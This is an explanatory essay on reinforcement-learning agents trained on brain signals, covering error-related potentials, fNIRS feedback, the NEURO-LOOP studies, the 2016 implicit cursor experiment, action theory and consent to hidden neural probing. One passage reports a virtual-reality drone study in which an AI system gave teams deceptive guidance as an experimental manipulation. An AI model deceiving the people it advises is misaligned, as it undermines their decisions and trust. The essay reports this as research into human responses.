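# Who steers a learning agent that is trained or commanded by a person's brain signals?

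## Brain signals as feedback for a learning agent

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into input for a machine. The best-known examples let a person move a cursor or a prosthesis by intending to. A smaller body of research uses the same equipment to train a learning agent, a program that chooses actions and uses feedback to revise how it chooses them. The feedback comes from the brain of a person who watches the agent or works alongside it.

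Suppose a robot arm is carrying a can across a cluttered table while a person in an electrode cap watches. The arm takes a short path that nearly touches a bottle. The person's brain reacts as it does to mistakes, a program detects the reaction, and after enough rounds the arm leaves more room around the bottles. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) introduces its method with a similar scene. The person's reactions affect the arm, but she gave no command, she may not have noticed that she reacted, and other people decided beforehand how her reactions would count. Whether she is steering the arm depends on how the system turns her brain signals into changes in the arm's behavior.

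### The signals and how far one can trust them

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The reaction in the scene above is an error-related potential (ErrP), a brief EEG response that appears when a person perceives an error or an unexpected outcome. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, collected the published timings and found that most peaks fall roughly between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the event. Otherwise, the results have little in common. People watching a cursor showed peaks at 200, 260 and 330 milliseconds, while people watching a robot showed peaks at 300 and 400. The reviewers looked for a characteristic waveform for each kind of error and did not find one.

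Researchers obtain these waveforms by averaging the EEG over all trials with an error, averaging it over all trials without one, and subtracting. Averaging cancels noise, but a learning agent can't wait for an average. It needs a verdict on a single event, and that is the job of the decoder, the trained model that turns a recorded signal into an estimate, here the probability that the user perceived an error. Decoders differ widely in how often they get single events right. The review gives about 60 per cent for eight people who watched a robot, about 73.5 per cent for twelve people across three set-ups, and about 90 per cent for the gesture-controlled robot that Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) built for *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*. (The 90 per cent is a balanced accuracy, the mean of the hit rates on wrong and on correct actions, which is the sensible measure where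 errors are rare.)

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead and uses the light that returns to estimate how much oxygenated and deoxygenated blood is in the front of the brain. Blood flow lags brain activity by five to seven seconds, according to *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025). In that time, a robot can finish one movement and be well into the next. But fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG and locates brain activity more precisely. In that study, decoders that classified whether an agent was doing well or badly reached an average F1 score of 0.67, where chance was 0.50. F1 combines the share of bad moments a decoder detects with the share of its detections that are correct. For people whose data was not used to train the decoder, scores fell to chance level, between 0.44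 and 0.54.

Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, also change over seconds and are even less specific. Two examples come from the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology's conference programme, *The Fifth Neuroadaptive Technology Conference* (2026). Neuroadaptive technology adjusts itself to an estimate of the user's mental state drawn from brain or body signals. Souhir Ezzedini combined both measures with EEG in 31 people doing a simplified air traffic control task, and the classifier recognised their level of mental workload with a mean accuracy of 78.2 per cent. Callum Smith described a mixed-reality system that dims the scene or vibrates when skin conductance rises above its resting level. Such signals indicate how a person is doing but don't single out one action of a machine as wrong, which may be why most work on learning agents relies on ErrPs.

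### Commands and reactions

An active BCI reads signals the user produces on purpose to give a command, for instance by imagining a movement of the left hand. A passive BCI, like the one used by the person watching the robot arm, reads reactions the user has anyway. It is attractive because it takes her no effort, whereas pressing a button after every movement of a robot soon becomes tiresome. But because she doesn't choose her reactions, she has no obvious way to withhold feedback.

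A single system can contain both deliberate commands and involuntary reactions. In a study by Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, participants used hand gestures of their own choosing to tell a robot where to go. The robot started with no information about what the gestures meant. When it moved the wrong way, the participant's ErrP signalled the error, and the robot learned the meaning of each gesture from this feedback. The participants did command the robot, but through their gestures rather than their brain signals.

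### One pass of the loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state s, a description of its situation such as the position of the arm and of the objects on the table. It takes an action a. It then receives a reward r, which is simply a number, and finds itself in a new state. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and training changes the policy so as to increase the total reward

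G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods also estimate a Q-value, written Q(s, a): the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from there. A detour around a bottle earns nothing at the time and pays off when the can arrives, and Q-values are how the agent keeps account of that.

The algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from. Engineers usually write it by hand, which takes expert knowledge of the task, and Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues present the ErrP as a way around that difficulty. In the version of Kim, Shin and Lee, one pass goes like this:

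1. The policy picks a movement for the arm in its present state.
2. The person reacts, and the system cuts out two seconds of EEG aligned to the event.
3. The decoder turns those two seconds into p, the estimated probability that the person perceived an error.
4. A formula turns the probability into a reward, r = 1 − p. The system combines this with a reward for the task itself, which depends on delivering the can and not hitting anything.
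5. The learning algorithm stores the step in memory and adjusts the policy so that movements with a higher expected total become more likely.

If the decoder outputs 0.8, the movement earns a reward of 0.2, whether the person disapproved or the decoder misread a blink, because the agent receives only the number. The formula is also a design choice. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a later paper from the same university, used α(0.5 − p), where p is the decoder's output and α is a weight. With α at 0.3, the same reaction gives a reward of −0.09. Shifting every reward by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length, but where an episode can end early, a small bonus for every step gives the agent an incentive to prolong it.

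The experiment with the can used a simulated arm and EEG recorded earlier from twelve people with a real robot, so nobody was watching the arm. The recordings apparently came from an experiment, also described by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, in which a robot turned its head either in the direction the participant had indicated with a keypress or in another direction. Replaying such recordings is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it means that the researchers' procedure, rather than anybody's perception of the arm, determined which reaction was paired with which movement. The 2017 gesture experiment did close the loop, with seven people, a real robot, and ErrPs as the only source of reward.

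### The parties to the result

The user is only one of five parties that shape what such an agent does. She supplies the reactions and, in some set-ups, also chooses the goal.

The decoder learned from examples labelled by a script rather than by the participant. The standard procedure is to show people a robot that makes scripted mistakes. In the gesture experiment, the script made 11 per cent of the training movements wrong. For *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, each participant watched six series of 80 correct and 10 wrong actions, for a total of 480 correct and 60 wrong. If a participant missed a mistake, or saw nothing wrong with it, her EEG was still labelled "error" in the training data.

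The designer of the reward decides how the decoder's output enters the total reward and how much weight it gets. In the experiments of Kim, Shin and Jang, the simulated arm succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts without any brain signal, in 37 per cent with α at 0.3, and in 14 per cent with α at 0.5. The brain signals helped the arm at the lower setting and apparently hindered it at the higher one, though results varied so much between runs that the exact figures deserve little weight.

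The agent also contributes, since it produces the behaviour the user reacts to. She can't disapprove of a path that the arm never tries. The last contributor is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system to use. The deployer picks the task and the users, and decides whether to calibrate the decoder for each user and when learning should stop. Given how fNIRS decoders perform on unfamiliar people, a deployer who skips calibration could end up with an agent that learns from nearly random feedback attributed to the user. In a laboratory, one team usually fills every role except the user's and the agent's, so it is easy to overlook that the roles are separate.

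### NEURO-LOOP

A group at Tufts University built the loop with fNIRS instead of EEG, and its papers show the division of labour unusually well. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) named the framework NEURO-LOOP and set its aim of aligning an agent with human goals and preferences without asking people to instruct it.

For the full dataset, which *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* presents, the group recruited 25 people. They either watched or controlled an agent in three simulated tasks: a robot that moves a cube, a lunar lander, and the game Flappy Bird. (The group calls these the "passive" and "active" tasks. Both use a passive BCI, because even the participants with a controller in their hands were not producing brain signals on purpose.) In the watching task the agent began with a near-optimal policy and at some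 point switched to a bad one. The robot would glide smoothly to the wrong place, or else jerk about and drop or throw the block. The experimenters labelled everything after the switch as bad. For a finer scale they compared each action of the robot with what ten near-optimal policies would have done in the same state, and took the average distance:

E(t) = (1/10) Σₖ ‖πₖ(sₜ) − aₜ‖

These labels measure how far the agent was from a good solution, as defined by other trained agents, and don't include participants' opinions. The decoder learned to predict the labels from blood oxygenation moderately well for two classes and less well for three (an average F1 of 0.46, with chance at 0.33). Even those scores may be somewhat inflated, because consecutive stretches of signal overlapped by several seconds. If neighbouring stretches were split between the training and test data, the decoder was tested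 partly on signal it had been trained on.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then fed the robot recordings of 21 people into the training of a new simulated robot. They let the decoder's output modify one of three quantities: the reward, the Q-value, or the priority that determines how often the algorithm revisits a stored step. The rule was the same each time,

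n = (x + c · μ) · β

where x is the original quantity, c the decoder's confidence, μ the value one would expect of that quantity for the class the decoder predicted, and β a scaling factor that the researchers set. Modifying the Q-value made the robot learn clearly faster. Modifying the priority helped a little. Modifying the reward, the most obvious place to put human feedback, did next to nothing. So whether these people's brains had any influence on the robot turned on where the engineers plugged the signal in. It also turned on when: the recordings helped most at the very start of training, and they stopped helping once the robot had got much beyond succeeding in a fifth of its attempts.

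The group also added random noise to the decoder's output and found that the gains shrank towards the baseline. They take this as evidence that the neural signal, rather than an artefact of the framework, produced the improvement. I think that is partly right, since the result does show that the decoder's verdicts help only when they are accurate.

The test cannot show whether the verdicts were the participants' own. The decoder was trained to predict the judgements of near-optimal policies, so the robot may have received a degraded copy of those judgements, decoded from people's brain signals. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the participant's judgement agrees with that of a near-optimal policy, but the labels do not guarantee this.

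### From the first passive interfaces to 2026

EEG studies of people's own mistakes go back at least to the start of the 1990s, and machines that adapt to a person's physiological state go back at least to the middle of that decade. Thorsten Zander and Christian Kothe set out the idea of the passive BCI in 2011. In 2016, Zander and colleagues had people guide a cursor to a target through EEG responses they did not deliberately control.

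According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, the first attempt to learn from ErrPs involved three people watching a cursor that moved the wrong way a fifth of the time. A later analysis of their recordings recovered the right policy after about 40 trials. Agents then learned from live signals, first with cursors and later with real robots. Papers from 2025 and 2026 study harder movements and add fNIRS. A separate line of work gives the user of an active BCI an AI copilot that helps complete the movement. Among the newest robot studies, the Korean experiments and NEURO-LOOP's robot training both use recorded signals, which in that respect is a step back from live learning.

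Little of this has left the laboratory, a complaint Lea Rabe made about neuroadaptive technology in general at the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology's conference in April 2026. The obstacles are partly technical. A German federal agency is funding NAFAS, a four-year project, with 30 million euros, and the first phase went mainly into data collection, mobile hardware and decoders that work without lengthy set-up. In a pilot study, Lucija Mihić Zidar applied EEG decoders to spoken conversation with an AI system. The workload decoder still worked, but with the agreement decoder it was hard to tell when a person was evaluating anything, because conversation, unlike an experiment, has no script that marks those moments. One proposed use is in surgery, where *Evaluating robotic actions* suggests using passive BCIs to get feedback for surgical robots from physicians who have no time to label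 data.

### Objective and authorship

"Is the person steering?" combines two questions. The first is whose objective the agent pursues. It could be what the user wants, what the labels encode, what the reward formula favours, or something else that training happened to produce. The second is who should be considered the action's author or held responsible for it.

The person who chooses a robot's movements can be different from the person whose preferences set the standard for them. The NEURO-LOOP participants who held the controller chose every movement of the robot themselves, but the decoder learned to grade those movements by a standard that came from policies they had never seen. The person watching the robot arm could be in the opposite position. The arm may come to keep exactly the distance from the bottles that she would like, without her having done anything that would count as moving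 it.

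## Influence, control and action: what counts as steering

The word "steering" covers several relations between a person and an outcome, and a brain-computer interface can establish one of them without the others.

The weakest is influence, which means that the outcome depends on the person's signal. If Y is the outcome and S the signal, S influences Y when setting S to a different value would change the odds of Y:

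P(Y | do(S = s)) ≠ P(Y | do(S = s′))

Here "do" means that somebody sets the signal from outside instead of observing it. A man whose snoring keeps his neighbour awake has influence in this sense.

Control requires more than influence. A person controls an outcome if she can bring it into line with her own goal and change it at will. The natural test is to have her adopt one goal and then another, and see whether the outcome follows each time. Control comes in degrees, since the outcome may follow her goal quickly or slowly, and reliably or only slightly more often than chance.

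An action is something the person does intentionally, with the outcome in view. Control and action usually go together, but not always. A train passenger within reach of the emergency brake has some control over whether the train passes the next station, but passing it is not something he does. A beginner at darts who aims at the bullseye and happens to hit it has influence but very little control, and philosophers disagree about whether he hit it intentionally.

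### The implicit cursor

Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, had people watch a cursor move around a grid with a red target node in one corner. Every three seconds the cursor jumped to a neighbouring node, in one of up to eight directions. The EEG analysis covers 19 people, including three who did only the calibration and 16 who went on to live trials.

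During calibration, the cursor made 600 random jumps per person on a 4 by 4 grid of nodes. The team measured the angle between each jump and the direction of the target. Jumps straight at the target (0 degrees) formed one class, and jumps of at least 135 degrees formed the other. The classifier learned to distinguish the two classes using signals from all 64 electrodes between 50 and 450 milliseconds after each jump. It never trained on jumps at angles in between, although the brain response at about 180 milliseconds varied roughly in proportion to the angle.

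In the live trials, the classifier used the participant's EEG to label each jump "correct" or "incorrect", and the cursor became more likely to repeat directions labeled "correct". The cursor had no other information about where the target was. The team compared it with a cursor that moved at random and with a simulated one that received perfect feedback but still picked its moves at random, weighted by the resulting probabilities.

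| Steps to reach the target | Random | EEG feedback | Perfect feedback (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The EEG feedback closed 82 per cent of the gap between random and perfect on the small grid and 88 per cent on the large one, on which the classifier had not been trained. The article's text calls these figures averages, but one of its charts labels them medians. They seem to be medians, because the article also describes 55 steps as twice the median for a random cursor on the small grid. This matters a little because a median does not show the bad runs. Seven of the 16 participants had a run on the small grid that hit the step limit without reaching the target.

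The team asked participants to judge whether each jump was "acceptable" or "not acceptable" for reaching the target, and to report their judgement by pressing one of two keys. The computer logged the key presses but did not use them to move the cursor. The team could then compare them with the classifier's output in an example run. Participants had signed a consent form after the team explained the experiment and the recording, but according to Zander and colleagues, they did not know that they had any influence on the cursor. The team does not explain in the main text how it established this. A participant who noticed that the cursor was improving might well have thought the key presses were responsible.

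Participants had to judge 120 jumps in a row against a target that somebody else had picked, and press a key after each. This task makes their reactions more uniform than those of someone idly watching. Neuroadaptive's *Human-Computer Interaction*, an article for general readers by Zander and Krol, understates the instruction by saying that participants had no artificial task and simply interpreted what they saw, as people do naturally.

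### Steering or sensing

One reason to call this steering is that information about the target's location could reach the cursor only through the participant. The cursor came to favour whichever of the four corners held the target, which was where the participant expected it to go. Zander and colleagues therefore speak of goal-oriented control and treat the cursor's final probabilities as a model of the participant's intent. The participant's lack of effort is not in itself an objection, because experienced drivers make most of their corrections without noticing them, and we still say they are steering.

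On the other view, the participant was a sensor. The experimenters chose the corner, and she supplied information, jump by jump, about whether the cursor was heading there. In the simulated condition, a few lines of code supplied the same information more accurately. Similarly, a heating system with a thermostat depends on the thermometer at every moment, but whoever sets the dial controls the room's temperature. Zander and Krol themselves come close to this view when they remark that "the computer was pushing ours", meaning our buttons, since it presented each situation and collected the response.

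Both sides can agree that the participants had influence, but they dispute whether the participants had control. Who chose the target doesn't settle this. In studies of active BCIs, the experimenter usually chooses the target too, and the user still controls the cursor because she could defy the instruction and send it elsewhere. Participants in the 2016 experiment had no reason to try this. They adopted the goal they were given, so their goal was always the same as the experimenters'.

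In other systems, a person can influence a decision without controlling it. At the 2026 conference of the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology, Christopher Baker presented a drone task in virtual reality in which teams received deceptive guidance from an AI system. People tended to follow the guidance, but their early brain responses still registered what was really on the screen. Baker's group simulated 11.7 million team decisions. Pooling the members' deliberate answers gave the right result in 42.6 per cent of cases, compared with 68.3 per cent for a strategy that separated the brain responses from the behaviour. If those figures hold up outside a simulation, they are a good argument for using people as sensors. But when a team member's brain response counts against her own answer, she loses control of the decision even though she has more influence over it.

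### If the user wants, learns or does something else

Zander and colleagues did not separate the participant's goal from their own, but their design allows fairly definite predictions about what would happen if someone did.

Suppose that a woman watching the cursor secretly prefers the corner opposite the marked one. If she follows the instruction and judges every jump by the marked corner, her reactions presumably follow the task, and the cursor goes where she does not want it. If she instead judges the jumps by her own corner, her reactions may follow that wish, depending on what the signal measures. If they do, the result depends on when she started judging this way. If she started after the calibration, the classifier detects her approval and the cursor moves to her corner.

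If she held the preference all along, the calibration labelled a jump straight at the marked corner "correct" although to her it was the worst jump possible, so the classifier learned to classify her disappointment as approval. In the live trials, a jump towards the marked corner disappoints her, the classifier outputs "correct", and the cursor repeats the jump. Her disapproval drives the cursor to the experimenters' target, and her influence is as strong as when she gets her way. (If she preferred either of the two remaining corners, the labels would bear almost no relation to her wishes, and the classifier would learn almost nothing.)

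Now suppose that somebody tells her about the link and nothing else in the setup changes. She can now plan to bring the cursor to the upper left corner by treating that corner as the goal. If her reactions follow whatever goal she adopts, she has control, though it is slow. At three seconds a jump, a typical run takes about 40 seconds on the small grid and 70 on the large one. She also meets the conditions for an action, because she adopts the goal in order to move the cursor. Telling her about the link would then have turned a passive BCI into an active one. But if her reactions follow the red node whatever she decides, knowing about the link lets her predict where the cursor will go, not direct it.

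She might also stop reacting by closing her eyes. But the classifier labels every stretch of EEG "correct" or "incorrect" and has no output for a missing reaction, so the cursor would receive arbitrary feedback and wander. On the small grid, a wandering cursor typically reaches the target after 27 jumps, so her refusal would only delay the outcome.

Keeping her eyes open and suppressing the reaction is probably harder. The final report of *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, a related project funded by the German research funder DFG, claims that people can neither choose when to feel an emotion nor prevent a computer from detecting it. That claim concerns emotions, and the summary gives no measurements of people trying to do either. The cursor's signal arose while people were judging jumps against a task, so someone who did mental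 arithmetic instead might well weaken it. To keep the cursor away from the target, though, she would have to react as if she wanted it somewhere else, which would require the kind of control supposed in the last example.

### Doing things without moving

Whether the cursor's jumps were the participants' actions is a separate question, treated most fully in philosophy. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) asks which events that people cause through a BCI count as actions. Philosophers have usually taken bodily movement as the standard case of action, but a BCI user can drive a wheelchair or paint a picture without moving a muscle.

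Steinert and colleagues see no obstacle in this disembodiment. They start from the causal theory of action, which goes back to Donald Davidson. According to that theory, an event is an action if mental states such as intentions cause it in the right way and also make sense of it as something the person had reason to do. The theory doesn't require muscles. Take someone who selects a red circle on a screen by imagining that she moves her thumb:

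1. She intends to select the circle and knows that imagining the thumb movement will do it.
2. She imagines the movement. This is a basic act, one that she does not perform by doing something else.
3. The interface detects the pattern in her brain activity and selects the circle.

The selection is still an action, though a non-basic one, because she does it by doing something else. Reaching for a glass is ordinarily basic, but it becomes non-basic with a BCI prosthesis. Steinert and colleagues reach the same conclusion about interfaces that detect which letter a user is attending to, because people direct their attention on purpose. In their view, events produced through a passive BCI are not actions, because they don't result from an intention to produce them. On this view, the 2016 participants did not move the cursor.

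The phrase "in the right way" needs explaining. Suppose Bob wants to shoot the sheriff, and the thought makes him so nervous that his finger cramps and the gun goes off. His intention caused the shot, but he had no control over it, and it seems wrong to call it his action. Steinert and colleagues therefore also require control, and they distinguish three forms of it. Executory control is the power to start a movement, guidance control is the power to alter its course, and veto control is the power to stop it. A user who sends a wheelchair to the bathroom with one command starts the trip but leaves the route to the machine, while a user who keeps commanding "right, right, right" also guides the wheelchair.

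Steinert and colleagues hold that either starting or guiding a movement can be enough to make it a person's action, but that vetoing is not. This matters because they expect future interfaces to predict what users want and begin movements unasked. Such interfaces may suit patients best, because giving commands by mental imagery is slow and tiring, but they would also remove the command that made the movement the patient's own.

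Disembodied action is harder to fit into criminal law than into philosophy. The US Model Penal Code and German legal doctrine both define an act as a bodily movement controlled by the will, so a deliberate BCI command may not legally be an act. Steinert and colleagues suggest widening the definition to include mental acts that have an effect in the external world. They admit that users would then lose, for those particular thoughts, the legal protection that thoughts otherwise have.

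Their rejection of the veto is open to doubt. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt described a driver who lets his car coast downhill because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. The car moves under his guidance even if he never intervenes, because he is ready to do so if necessary. Steinert and colleagues themselves grant that driving from Paris to Rome is an action, though most of the driver's movements are automatic. Someone who knew how the cursor worked, liked its route and had a hand on the switch would be much like Frankfurt's driver. The 2016 participants were not in that position because they didn't know there was anything to guide.

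Davidson's own work raises a second difficulty. In his best-known example, a man flips a switch, lights up the room, and thereby alerts a prowler he knows nothing about. Davidson counted this as a single action with several descriptions, so the man did alert the prowler, though not intentionally. The participants in the cursor experiment judged each jump intentionally, because the team had asked them to. If their judging produced the signal that redirected the cursor, then on Davidson's account they moved the cursor unintentionally. That is a weaker relation than intentional action, but a stronger one than Steinert and colleagues allow.

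This conclusion could fail for two reasons. First, a response that peaks 180 milliseconds after the jump may precede the judgement rather than result from it. Second, some philosophers, among them Pamela Hieronymi and Tillmann Vierkant, deny that judging is an intentional act. We can decide to consider a question, but we can't simply decide to find a given answer true. Steinert and colleagues noted that a BCI that responded to judgements would let a non-intentional mental act move things in the world, but said they knew of no such device. The cursor experiment, which had appeared about a year earlier, comes close to being one.

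Jennifer Hornsby's theory, on which an action consists in trying to do something, allows for disembodied action even more readily, since a person can try without moving. But it doesn't support the claim that the participants acted on the cursor, because they were trying to judge, not to move it.

*Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*, a 2021 article in *Philosophy Compass*, compares neural devices to caregivers and relatives who help a disabled person do things, and describes user and device as sharing a "co-agency". The comparison fits a prosthesis that completes a reach its user has begun, but it fits the 2016 cursor badly. A caregiver helps with something the person is trying to do, and the person can say when the caregiver has misunderstood. The participants were not trying to move the cursor anywhere, and the keys they could have used to object were not connected to it.

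### Machines that ask the brain

Each jump of the cursor changed its position and also provoked a reaction from which the system learned. *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics* (Krol and Zander, 2019) calls such an event a cognitive probe, meaning something a system does, or makes use of, in order to learn from the user's brain response to it. A probe can be conspicuous, like a series of test tones that reveals how busy a person is, or it can be something that would have happened anyway. For example, a computer might detect that certain notifications raise its user's workload and learn to hold them back when she is already busy. Krol and Zander's more speculative example is an electronic book that registers how the reader responds to each passage, infers which character she likes best, and rewrites the following pages accordingly.

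The 2016 cursor drew its jumps at random from its current probabilities. A more efficient system would choose the events that tell it most, a method that machine learning calls active learning. One standard rule picks the event x with the largest expected gain in information,

x* = argmaxₓ [H(θ) − E(H(θ | y, x))]

where θ is what the system wants to find out, y is the decoded reaction, E is the average over possible reactions, and H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. With four equally likely corners, H(θ) is 2 bits. Suppose that the user approves of a jump north whenever the target is one of the two northern corners. With a perfect decoder, a jump north yields 1 bit and a jump east yields another, so two jumps identify the target. With a decoder that is right 80 per cent of the time, a jump yields only about 0.28 bits, and the system needs seven or more.

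This rule ignores what the user would like to happen. Suppose the system has narrowed her target down to two corners, the north-east with a probability of 90 per cent and the north-west with 10 per cent. If she approves of a diagonal jump only when it leads to her corner, a jump to the north-west is exactly as informative as a jump to the north-east, although she will dislike it nine times out of ten. A designer can add a term for her satisfaction, but then someone has to decide how much satisfaction to give up for information.

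Zander and colleagues warned in 2016 that neuroadaptive systems have an agenda, in the sense that they start each exchange and can direct it towards the information they are built to collect. They asked designers to make sure this agenda does not conflict with the user's intention, and they called the reliance on users' automatic responses a potential danger to informed consent.

### Consent to questions nobody hears

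A person can ordinarily decline to answer a question, but only if she notices it. Krol and Zander point out that designers can hide probes and that users may be unable to suppress their responses. In the cursor experiment, participants did not know what their brain activity was doing, even though they had signed a consent form and an ethics committee had approved the procedure. People can therefore agree to a recording without agreeing to be interrogated through it.

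A system that chooses its own probes widens the gap. It selects later probes based on earlier responses, so nobody can list in advance every probe it will use. A consent form could still name the subject, such as workload or preferred directions, and exclude others, but it could not describe exactly what the user will disclose.

Krol and Zander call for full disclosure and want the data to belong to the user. They argue that employees should control access both to their individual responses and to any model the system has built from them. A system that probes emotions has to influence them, and Krol and Zander want safeguards against feedback loops that push a person towards extremes. At the conference of the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology, Aida Ponce Del Castillo argued that EU law treats neural signals as personal data when they can be linked to an identifiable worker, with stricter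 rules when they reveal something about health. Ponce Del Castillo also argued that relying on consent is "structurally fragile" when the employer is asking for it.

Telling users what a system does with their reactions can also change how much they steer it. The woman who learned how the cursor worked gained a chance to direct it. Disclosure can change the reactions too, so even a well-meaning engineer who wants clean, spontaneous signals has a reason to say as little as possible.

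In *Create no evil?*, Krol and Zander propose that researchers deliberately build neurotechnology that violates people's values, under controlled laboratory conditions. They argue that neuroethics has so far dealt mostly with possible future risks, and that a working demonstrator would remove doubt that such risks are real. They suggest a system that uses cognitive probing to do exactly what its user would not want. They also reinterpret their own cursor experiment as evidence that a computer can access people's preferences without their noticing. They would require a full ethical review beforehand and a debriefing that tells participants what happened to them, why, and what will happen to their data.

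The proposal is reasonable, but the debriefing comes after the system has obtained the information, and an experiment about hidden probes can't announce them first. Participants could agree in advance to some unspecified concealment, as they do in much of psychology, and receive the right to have their data deleted afterwards. A cursor that reached the experimenters' corner because of a participant's disapproval would make a good demonstration. The 2016 team's equipment would be enough, provided that the participant had a private goal during calibration and the signal tracked that goal.

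## Whether a brain reaction expresses a preference

If a cursor heads for the very corner its watcher dislikes, the classifier may have read her brain correctly while the designers misread her. Anyone who trains an agent on brain reactions relies on an inference from a voltage on the scalp to something a person wants, and the inference has four steps:

1. The signal marks a reaction. This fails when the decoder responds to a blink, a clenched jaw or a loose electrode.
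2. The reaction marks an evaluation, a judgement that the event was good or bad. This fails when the event merely surprised her or caught her eye.
3. The evaluation reflects a preference, something she wants or would choose. This fails when she was judging by somebody else's standard, or when she would accept an unpleasant event for the sake of what follows.
4. She endorses the preference, meaning that she stands by it on reflection. This fails when she has the desire and wishes she didn't.

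If each of the four steps holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones hold, all four hold only about two-thirds of the time. Better electrodes and filters mostly help with the first step, and the other three depend on what the reaction means.

### Surprise, salience or disapproval

A person's brain can respond to a robot's mistake because the mistake is unexpected, because it is conspicuous (the arm jerks, for example), or because the person judges it to be bad. Psychologists use "valence" for how good or bad an event is and "salience" for how strongly it stands out, and they often count surprise as a kind of salience.

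The distinction has a simple mathematical form. A prediction error is the difference between the value of an outcome, o, and the value the person expected, e:

δ = o − e

*Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* separates the signed error, δ, which rises when an outcome is better than expected and falls when it is worse, from the unsigned error, |δ|, which grows with any departure from expectation. If someone expects to win £5 and wins nothing, δ is −5, and if she wins £10, δ is +5. In both cases |δ| is 5, so a decoder that picks up the unsigned error can't tell a better outcome from a worse one. If the robot arm found an unexpectedly good way round the bottles, the watcher's brain would react, the decoder would report a probable error, and the agent would lose reward for an improvement.

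Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which people guess or gamble and then learn the result. Researchers measure the feedback-related negativity (FRN), a dip in the EEG about a third of a second after the feedback and a close relative of the ErrP. There is a good case that it reflects valence. A review, *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning*, calls the larger FRN after negative feedback the most consistent finding in the field, whether or not money is at stake. *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* found effects of both valence and surprise. "Wrong" drew a larger response than "correct", and unexpected feedback drew a larger one than expected feedback. Valence had the stronger effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.58 against 0.27. (Partial eta squared is the share of variance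 an effect explains once the other effects have been set aside.)

*The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error* found that the feedback-related negativity (FRN) was not always larger for the worse outcome. In one condition participants could win or not win, and in another they could lose or not lose. Avoiding a loss is clearly the better result, yet it produced the larger FRN. The FRN seemed to respond to the absence of a win or a loss, and rare outcomes enlarged it in both conditions. An earlier study by Holroyd and colleagues had found otherwise. In *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016) used money and painful electric shocks to test two theories. The first holds that the FRN signals an outcome worse than expected, and the second, the salience theory, that the middle of the frontal lobe responds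 to any violated expectation, good or bad. They concluded in favor of the salience theory.

The response probably mixes the two, in proportions that depend on the task. An engineer who wants a robot to stop knocking over bottles may not care about the mixture, because a falling bottle is unexpected, conspicuous and bad. The mixture matters when an agent does something new and good, or makes the same mistake so regularly that it no longer surprises anyone.

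### Telling people to avoid the target

In the 2016 cursor experiment, a good jump always led towards a red node, so the classifier might have detected little more than a shift of attention to something bright. Zander and colleagues interpreted the signal through predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts events and registers mismatches. They argued that what people expect relates closely to what they intend. But the cursor moved at random during calibration, which gave participants little reason to expect any particular jump. From a node in the middle of the grid with the target diagonally ahead, one of the eight possible jumps leads straight to the target and three lead at least 135 degrees away from it. The classifier could therefore have separated the two classes by detecting a response to the rarity of good jumps.

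Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues (2022), in *NAT19 Programme*, describe a 2019 experiment that separates salience from valence. They used one larger grid and highlighted only its centre. They told participants in one condition that the cursor's goal was to reach the centre, and in the other that it was to stay away. Eight people completed both conditions in counterbalanced order. A jump towards the centre looked the same in both conditions but was good under one instruction and bad under the other.

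The classifier distinguished jumps towards the centre from jumps away from it in both conditions, with an average accuracy of 83 per cent when the centre was the goal and 71 per cent when it was the place to avoid. The images were identical, so a classifier that used only visual salience should have done equally well in both. The team also split the EEG into components and traced them to parts of the brain. Activity in the visual cortex varied with the direction of the jump but did not differ consistently between the instructions. Activity further forward, resembling the medial prefrontal source the team had identified in 2016, varied with both the direction and the instruction.

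The conference paper on these eight people, *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, concludes that both processes play a role. That seems about right, but the gap in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may watch a goal more closely than a place they are told to avoid. If so, the instruction changed their attention, and the classifier became more accurate without detecting approval.

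Three of the researchers continued the work with Klaus Gramann and reported their results in *NAT22 Neuroadaptive Technology Conference 2022* (2022). One classifier isolated valence by comparing jumps in the same direction that participants had interpreted differently. Another isolated salience by comparing jumps in different directions that participants had interpreted the same way. The valence classifier drew more on medial prefrontal sources, and the salience classifier drew more on sources towards the back of the head.

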